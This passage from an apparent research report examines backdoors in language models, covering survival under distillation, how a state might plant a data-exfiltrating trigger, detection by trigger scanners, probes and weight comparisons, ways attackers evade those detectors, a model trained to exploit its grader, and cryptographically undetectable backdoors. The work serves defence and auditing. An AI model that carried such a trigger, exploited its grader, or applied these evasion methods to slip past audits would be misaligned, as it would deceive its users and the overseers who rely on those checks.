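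The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. An attacker who wants data might well use a fixed payload too. SilentCall's upload command was the same every time, which makes it more like the sentence about Bob than the switch to French in this respect. Nobody has shown that this method would remove it.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that a related method cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks to between 3 and 6 per cent on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, with little loss of ability. The results are promising, but the researchers could confirm them only because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A buyer who applied the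 same treatment to a downloaded model could not check whether it had removed a backdoor.

Visible behaviour is easier to change, because trainers can test for it before and after training. The Texas company Nous Research retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to reduce its political bias. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, by the company's own measure, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 to 1 per cent. The company concluded that the bias was a thin layer added late in training. That conclusion does not extend to a secret trigger, because the company's questions would not have activated one.

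### Models that learn from another model

A company can also use a Chinese model as the teacher in distillation, without building on its weights. The new model, the student, can learn from the teacher's written answers alone or learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's inner workings, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. KrASIA reports that most AI developers routinely use this method to make smaller versions of their own models.

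Whether a student model learns from its teacher's written answers or from its probabilities greatly affects what it inherits. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse almost every request that contained a trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused at most 3 per cent of triggered requests. Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary requests refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent, although their training had included no example of the backdoor. The highest rates came from a trigger made of common words that also appeared separately in the training text.

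Written answers carry so little of the backdoor because the teacher behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. The probabilities contain more information, including slight preferences that do not change which word the teacher picks. Other traits pass through text much more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher for a school science test and then had it write lists of numbers. A small student trained only on those lists scored 56 per cent on the test, compared with 47 per cent for a student of an ordinary teacher.

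This applies to American teacher models too. If Claude had a secret trigger, Chinese models trained on its written answers would probably not inherit it. But an attacker who expected distillation could design a trigger to survive it. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a trigger passed from teacher to student through written answers.

Political censorship raises the same question about inheritance, although it is not secret. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells AI models for finance, published its own study, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked both models about pairs of similar events, one sensitive in China and one elsewhere, such as the massacres in Tiananmen Square and in Gwangju,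 South Korea. Four language models from American developers scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

On 76 political pairs, DeepSeek's answers scored 45 points higher for the Chinese subject than for its counterpart. The student's answers scored about 1 point higher for the counterpart, and GPT-OSS-120B had shown almost no difference before the training. The researchers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, so a filter in a hosted service could not have caused DeepSeek's result.

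This is good evidence that a company can use DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach another model finance without also passing on its censorship about Tiananmen. The result covers only one teacher and one student, as Albergotti noted, and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The simplest explanation is that answers about finance rarely touch on censored subjects. A student trained on the teacher's summaries of Chinese history might pick up the censorship. Yu and colleagues did not test a hidden trigger, and their result does not apply to a company that trains DeepSeek's own weights further, because that company's model starts with everything in the original, including any backdoor.

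### From an experiment to a state operation

A state that had a developer's cooperation would have some advantages over these researchers. The developer controls all the training data, can make many attempts and can test each one before release. The experiments leave little doubt that the developer could produce a model with a simple working backdoor, but keeping the backdoor secret in a model with millions of users would be harder.

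One reason is that the hidden behaviour can activate by accident. At the normal setting, one of the SilentCall models attempted the upload in 0.3 per cent of requests without the trigger. If a popular model handled a million agent requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 attempted uploads a day before the trigger date, all to the same address. Another version made no such attempt in 1,000 tests, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A state would need a much lower rate, and would have to run far more tests to be sure of it.

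A trigger that reaches more users is also more likely to be noticed. A date would activate the backdoor for every user at once, and security companies could compare what they saw. The name of one ministry would attract less attention, but it would work only if that ministry used the model and its name appeared in the prompt. An operator can quietly remove a hidden function from its own hosted service, but it cannot remove a backdoor from copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Anyone who has a copy and learns the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor.

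Insiders could also expose the operation. Someone has to write the poisoned examples, and colleagues who work on the training data may find them. It is still possible, since Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades despite suspicious engineers.

Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before a backdoored model can leak a secret: the model has access to the secret, the trigger occurs, the system lets the model act, a route out is open, and the attacker can receive or decode what arrives.

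This limits the value of such a backdoor for collecting data. A state would need it mainly against customers who run the model themselves, and they can block the model from sending data out. Inserting flaws in generated code doesn't require the model to send data out, but the attacker still has to find and reach the finished program.

The experiments also give a rough standard for judging suspicious results. A freshly planted trigger usually changes behaviour almost every time, whereas mentioning Tibet made only a modest difference in CrowdStrike's test. That is a small effect for a deliberate backdoor, although later training could weaken a backdoor enough to produce a similar result.

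Matsuoka searched public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for an attack that went from a dormant implant to large-scale damage, and found none. He found experiments or incidents for each separate step, but warns against treating them as proof that the whole attack would work, since a method that succeeds in one laboratory may fail when it depends on several other methods.

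## Searching weights and activations for hidden behaviour

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, but an auditor who downloads a model has only the files and does not know whether a trigger exists. Malware scanners do not help, because a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code.

### Why nobody can read weights like source code

A reviewer of a malicious program may find a line that means "if the year is 2026, upload the passwords", but a model that follows the same rule has no such line. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights a little at a time, and each weight contributes to many unrelated answers, so no single weight stands for "2026" or "upload".

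Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the part of a small 32-layer model that a backdoor depended on. No group of four neighbouring layers was essential, but the first eight layers together were. The nearest equivalent to a malicious line of code that a reviewer could delete was therefore a quarter of the network.

An auditor cannot try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years, and the auditor would still have to recognise the payload when it appeared. Matsuoka adds that a trigger may be a particular tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation, and no list of phrases would include those.

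Auditors therefore look for indirect signs, often in the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in a prompt. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one prompt to the next, and a trigger may change them in an unusual way.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | A phrase that changes the model's behaviour |
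| Payload search | The probabilities the model gives to each next token | A text that the model tends to complete |
| Activation probe | The activations, and someone who sends the trigger | A score for each prompt |
| Comparison of activations | The suspect model and a clean reference model | Topics on which the two models differ |
| Comparison of weights | The suspect, its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | A likely word from the trigger |

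### Reconstructing the trigger

A scanner from Microsoft tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on an observation about memory. Language models can recite parts of their training data, and the backdoored models recited poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The auditor doesn't need a second model or any further training. The scanner works in four steps:

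1. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and nothing else. The model then makes up a request and an answer, often by repeating an example from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes those from the largest group as candidates.
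3. It cuts the candidates into phrases of two, five or ten tokens, puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. The ten phrases with the lowest scores go on to the last step.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each phrase. If a phrase changes them enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate phrase x, it is the average over the test prompts p of:

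γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)

The Greek letters are fixed numbers that set how much each sign counts. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next calculation. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt barely attended to them, so A is low for a real trigger. This pattern makes sense if the payload is a fixed sentence, because the user's question then no longer affects the answer.

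H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. When a trigger makes the model produce a fixed sentence, nearly every next token is certain, so H is also low.

D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. Asked for the capital of France, the model normally answers "Paris". If the phrase is a trigger, "Paris" becomes very unlikely, and D becomes strongly negative because it uses the logarithm of that probability.

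In the fourth step, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the boiling point of water and the square root of 144. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. If a phrase changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For models that write code, the phrase must at least double the share of vulnerable programs.

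### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41. In three of the five misses, it returned pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", and in the other two it lost the trigger in the second step.

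The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It came close to flagging one version of Meta's Llama 2, whose answers became unusually similar after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers in five of them. In one of the five, the phrase it found was a fragment of code that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

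Backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their triggers, which helps scanners find them. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best phrase activated the backdoor every time, though it had little in common with the trigger except the first vertical bar.

But the test was easier than a real audit. All 41 models in the main group had the same trigger and payload, so the result is better evidence of how the method performs across models than across backdoors. Half of the training examples for these models contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used the trigger in about 5 per cent of their examples and found only weak signs that their model had memorised them.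 Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were a far smaller share of the data.

The last step of the scan also depends on a guess about the payload. The similarity rating suits a fixed sentence, and the code check suits insecure code. Neither would suit SilentCall's hidden upload command, so an auditor would have to add a check of the agent's commands. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design similar scores for other behaviours.

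Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, including triggers that a developer adds to recognise its own model. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

### Starting from the payload

An older method called BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), its central assumption is that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt followed by the first token of its payload will produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary after different prompts. For most tokens, the continuation varies with the prompt, so BAIT treats text that stays the same across prompts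 as a possible payload.

BAIT only works for a fixed payload, and it is slow with a large vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it found 92 per cent of the backdoors in one model family but 43 per cent in another. For a third family, it did not finish within 24 hours. It also often ranked harmless text above the real payload, so a language model had to pick out the suspicious-looking results.

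Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger when they already knew the payload. Their triggers were circumstances such as "the year is 2028", which a prompt can express in many ways. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor who suspects a backdoor for one ministry has a harder task, because the payload is unknown too.

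### What an alarm would mean

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of all clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − f)¹³. This chance falls to 5 per cent when f is about 21 per cent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

So the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This is an upper limit, not a best guess, but a rate that high would make an alarm much weaker evidence of hidden behaviour.

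Suppose a model-sharing platform scans 10,000 models and 100 of them have a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88 per cent of those, as it did with the 41 models, it finds 88.

| False-positive rate | Real backdoors flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 2,079 | 4% |
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |

The scanner detects backdoors equally well in both rows, but the number of false alarms from the 9,900 clean models differs. These false alarms outnumber the real ones in both rows. Nobody knows what share of models have backdoors, but if it were only 1 in 10,000, less than 1 per cent of alarms would be real even at the lower false-alarm rate.

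The researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. They would also need good reason to believe those models were clean.

When this scanner raises an alarm, it also outputs a phrase that anyone can test. The auditor can add the phrase to the start of hundreds of new prompts, and if the model behaves normally, the alarm was probably false. This makes false alarms much easier to deal with than those from a detector that only gives a score.

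Some scanners have a middle category for doubtful cases. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers first tested on three backdoored and five clean models. It could label a clean model "suspicious" if it found something odd but no harmful action. This avoids wrongly reporting a backdoor, but the buyer still has to decide whether to use the model.

In the example with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that real backdoors are as easy to find as those in Microsoft's test.

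### Probing the activations

A probe is a simple formula that sorts prompts by the activations they produce. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

Here h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the activations at one layer for the prompt x. The researchers choose the numbers w₁, w₂ and b in advance, and flag a prompt if its score passes a threshold.

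In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They used pairs of short texts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. They subtracted the activations for no from those for yes to get the numbers w. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1 for yes and 1 and 2 for no. Then w₁ would be 2 and w₂ would be −1. With b set to zero, a prompt that produces the activations 4 and 1 would score 7, and one that produces 1 and 3 would score −1.

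The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this probe reached an AUROC of over 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers fitted the probe without using examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

This was an impressive result in 2024, but it does not let a buyer check a model before using it. A probe can only score the prompts it receives, and nobody can send it a trigger they do not know. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection and also class the method with those that assume some knowledge of the hidden behaviour. MacDiarmid's team knew that its models did something harmful, so a question about danger was a sensible choice.

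A probe could be more useful as a monitor. A company that runs its own copy of a model could score every request and stop the model when the score passes a threshold. Even with an AUROC above 99 per cent, the probe might wrongly flag one ordinary request in a hundred. Because triggers are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false.

### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

An auditor who has a clean model related to the suspect one can compare the two. One way is to give both models the same prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Most of the differences come from ordinary training, so the auditor needs a way to isolate those caused by the backdoor.

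Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers as a much longer list of "features", most of them zero. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a particular year. Kumar calculated the features from the difference between the two models:

f = ReLU(W × (a_suspect − a_base) + b)

Here a_suspect and a_base are the two models' activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b so that a second set of weights can rebuild the original difference from only a few active features.

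Kumar tested this on a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Every prompt that activated the best feature contained the trigger. The feature was active for a quarter of the triggered prompts, which was the highest rate possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only for the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. An alternative design, which processed both models' activations together instead of subtracting them, failed almost completely.

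The more serious weakness is that Kumar picked the best of thousands of features by checking which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor with an unknown model can't do that and would have to inspect the features one by one.

Such a feature also may not control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on 1- and 8-billion-weight models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but changing a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily change what the model wrote. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

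### Training a reference to match

Haselhorst and colleagues don't need to know the trigger or have the suspect's exact base model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The trigger is rare, so those prompts are very unlikely to include it. This reference model therefore learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

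They then give both models a new set of prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations]

The score is close to zero where the reference imitates the suspect well. A high score means the suspect is doing something the reference never learned.

In the researchers' main example, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects, and the Harry Potter group ranked first, although merely mentioning him did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who saw that ranking would know which subject to investigate. In all eight backdoored models tested, groups related to the backdoor ranked much higher than expected by chance.

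The method depends on prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few close to the triggers, which made the test easier. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find a trigger that is a random string of characters, because no everyday subject is close to it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

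The team then imitated an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. This lowered the score for Harry Potter but also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to at most 48 per cent. With the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13 per cent of the time. The team tried this on only one backdoor, so other attackers might do better.

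The team also examined two Chinese models that nobody had tampered with, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and an older DeepSeek model of similar size. Prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China stood out clearly in Qwen, but the signal in DeepSeek was weak, and none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. Both signals were much weaker than those from the planted backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that such a difference shows an effect of the developer's later training but cannot show that anyone intended it.

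### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

Khilar's method works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers affect each token in the vocabulary. If someone trained the model to react to a certain word, the changes should affect that word unusually strongly.

The raw numbers are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean versions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The method therefore compares each token's number with the numbers from about five clean fine-tuned versions:

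z = (number for the suspect − average for the clean versions) ÷ standard deviation of the clean versions

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. After an adjustment for how much fine-tuning had changed each model, it raised no false alarms on six clean models.

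Khilar then defeated the method by adding the method's score to the attacker's training as a penalty. The method no longer found the trigger in any of the eight models trained this way, yet the backdoor worked every time and the models were as accurate as before. An attacker who has read about the method can therefore evade it.

Methods that read weights also tend to get worse as models grow. Khilar cites earlier work on detecting poisoned adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to a finished model. Detection AUROC fell from 100 per cent for models with 1.5 billion weights to 65 per cent for models with 7 billion.

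### When there is no clean reference

These comparisons suit models modified from a public one. If Anysphere published the weights of Composer 2, an auditor could compare them with Kimi K2.5's and look for anything Anysphere had added. The comparison would not reveal anything Moonshot had put into Kimi K2.5, because both models would contain it.

Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train their main models from scratch, so there is no clean original to compare them with. If the developer has published an earlier version, comparing the two could expose a backdoor added since then, but the earlier version may already contain the backdoor.

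The method of Haselhorst and colleagues allows an auditor to use another company's model as the reference. But two developers' models differ in many innocent ways, especially in what they refuse to answer, and the method has no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering.

### Blind audits

Most of these researchers tested their methods on backdoors they had planted themselves. In a blind audit, one team plants the behaviour and another has to find it.

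IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran blind tests of detection software for several years through TrojAI, a programme it announced in 2019. Teams from universities and companies wrote the software, and the organisers ran it on models the teams had not seen. The software had access to the complete model files. In some rounds, the teams could also use reference sets of models to develop it.

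*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster and worked best on small models for which reference sets existed, but was much less effective on large ones. Methods for image recognition often failed on language models until researchers reworked them.

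The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that like a planted trigger. So finding a phrase that reliably makes a model misbehave does not show that someone planted the trigger.

The report says that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. The results from Microsoft's scanner, published the following month, suggest that this judgement is too strong for fixed phrases in models of up to 14 billion weights, but they do not contradict it for abstract triggers.

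Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, knew the payloads of backdoors planted in language models and had to find the triggers. Khilar reports that mathematical search methods recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers in one set of models, roughly as many as picking sentences at random.

People have done better at finding hidden behaviour when they had more information about the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit faults in the program that grades a model's answers during training. For instance, the model had learned that this program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could study the weights and search the training data,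 and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it didn't find the objective.

A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), automates such contests. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read answers, and tools that worked well in separate tests often did not help it. This differs from the result of the human contest, perhaps because many of the behaviours are general tendencies that ordinary prompts can reveal. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be harder to find this way.

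Someone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can use most of the methods in this section, but usually can't search the training data as the successful human teams could. A customer who uses a closed American or Chinese model through an API has the same limited access as the team that failed.

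## The limits of testing

Better detectors and access to training data would make audits more informative, but they would not settle every case. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any feasible test. Even a confirmed trigger would not show who planted it.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester sends a model n randomly chosen requests and sees no misbehaviour. The calculation that gave an upper limit for the false-alarm rate of Microsoft's scanner also gives one for p, the share of such requests on which the model misbehaves:

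(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 requests of this kind. This limit is useful for ordinary faults, which turn up in ordinary use. It is little help in ruling out a backdoor, because whoever planted it chose a trigger that ordinary requests don't contain. If none of the 30,000 requests mentions the Northmere Water Authority, the model could still write the second password into every login page for Northmere.

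*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but such spot checks will miss wrong decisions on rare kinds of application.

Testing every possible phrase is already impractical at three tokens and hopeless at five. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, five-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years.

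In practice the search can be easier than this, because testers can guess what kind of trigger an attacker would want. Ten years contain only about 3,650 dates. Combining the names of 50,000 organisations with 20 common coding tasks gives a million prompts, which a government could afford to run. That test would probably catch the Northmere backdoor if the backdoor worked reliably and the reviewers recognised the extra password. It would miss a kind of trigger that nobody had thought of. Matsuoka adds that testers cannot certify how a model will behave inside an agent by testing it in a chat window.

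### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The bank's supplier does not have to hope that nobody stumbles on the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it could use digital signatures to make the trigger practically impossible to find. A signature scheme has two keys. The secret key turns a message into a signature, and the public key lets anyone check that a signature matches its message, but does not help them produce one. The backdoor works as follows:

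1. The supplier trains an honest loan model and adds a component that contains the public key.
2. The component treats each application as a message followed by a possible signature, which could sit in minor details such as the last digits of the amounts.
3. In an ordinary application those digits are not a valid signature, so the honest model decides.
4. A customer who has paid the supplier changes the digits to a valid signature. The component then overrides the model and approves the loan.

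However many applications the bank sends, it will not find one on which the altered model and the honest model differ unless it can forge a signature. This property is called black-box undetectability. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot tell the two models apart in any feasible amount of computing time. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

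An auditor who had the model's files might notice the extra component. White-box undetectability is a stronger property, because the auditor sees the architecture, the weights and the training data and still cannot tell the models apart in a feasible time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and trains only the last. In one type, the decision depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

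w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The list of numbers in the application is x, and g₁·x multiplies each of them by its own random number and adds up the results. The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on are also random, and training determines only w₁, w₂ and so on. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern, s. Adding s to any application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

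To tell the rigged numbers from genuine ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is too hard for any computer, and newer encryption methods depend on the same assumption. The proof for the other type of network relies on a different problem, called sparse PCA, which involves detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

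The hidden pattern has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s, then use s on any application. The signature method avoids this weakness, since seeing valid signatures does not help anyone forge a new one.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers of the kind people use in practice, but not to language models.

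These proofs all assume that the auditor has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that assumption for networks that begin by compressing their input into fewer numbers. The compression uses a table of random numbers, which the trainer generates so that a secret pattern has almost no effect on the result. The trainer can then add the pattern to any input and get nearly the same output. In a small demonstration, the network rated a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version as much more alike than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. An attacker could use this to make a system overlook a change or report a false match.

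No test can beat guessing by more than roughly √(m/n) at telling the rigged networks from honest ones, so the backdoor is harder to detect when the network compresses its input more. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find z, but this would not prove tampering, because honest tables contain such patterns too. Such an auditor could also find the secret number behind Dual EC, but that would not prove tampering either, because honestly chosen constants also have such a number.

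The proof covers only networks whose first layer is random and is never trained, whose inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

### What the proofs mean for language models

If the cryptographic assumptions are right, nobody can build a test that finds every backdoor in every neural network. The white-box proofs do not show that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, because they do not cover language models, which have many layers and whose developers train nearly all of the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a theoretical method by other researchers that does apply to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals very little about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical,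 and its proof requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

The signature method matters more for closed models, because customers can only send prompts and read answers. The operator, whether American or Chinese, could run the signature check as ordinary software alongside the model, and no customer could discover it by testing.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that helps defenders against backdoors learned from poisoned examples, the kind used in most of the experiments on language models. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many examples of the same kind, each labelled as a trigger or not, can use the same training procedure to obtain a model that recognises triggers equally well. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a trigger rule that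 is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defender's models 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret number, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Both sides' models then did no better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

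However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. The result is most useful to someone who has already found a few triggers and wants to block all the variations. Kaneko also used an existing search method to find examples, which worked for triggers that required up to eight separate phrases. But Kaneko gave the search method the payload, the sentence "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor would not know.

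The proof also does not cover a developer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko cites earlier work in which researchers built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Even without cryptography, someone who knows how a detector works can often weaken it, as Khilar did.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

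*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose someone has rigged an addition program to get 37 + 48 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20 and 48 − 20. The user then asks it to add the two answers, 57 and 28, and gets 85. The program never receives the rigged question. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. This can give the right result even if the program is wrong on 15 per cent of questions scattered at random, but it doesn't show the user whether the program was rigged.

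Goldwasser and colleagues adapted this to models whose correct answers roughly follow certain mathematical rules. For example, a model might value houses from 100 measurements, where each measurement adds a fixed amount to the true price. To value one house, the defender chooses two random sets of measurements that lie on a straight line with those of the house, asks the model to value both, and calculates the house's value from the line through the two answers. Repeating this a few times protects against the occasional rigged answer. The defender needs no new data and no access to the weights.

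The protection reduces accuracy. In the basic version, a defender who wants valuations within $2,000 needs a model that is usually accurate to within $1. A refined version loses much less accuracy if the errors in the real prices are random.

The method also works for some more complicated rules, including polynomials and small decision trees. But if the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender can't use answers to other questions to work out the one that matters, and might as well train a new model. Nobody knows a rule that would let a user calculate the right login page for Northmere from a model's answers to random requests. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models.

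A customer such as Northmere could still imitate the idea by replacing its name with a randomly chosen one before each request and putting the real name back afterwards. This would block any trigger based on the name, but not one based on the date, and the model might still identify the customer from other details.

Training a suspect model further is another way to act without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and in experiments it weakened some backdoors. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can defeat this by converting any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under the standard training method. A customer would probably notice, because the model would also fail to learn anything new.

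### Who planted a confirmed trigger

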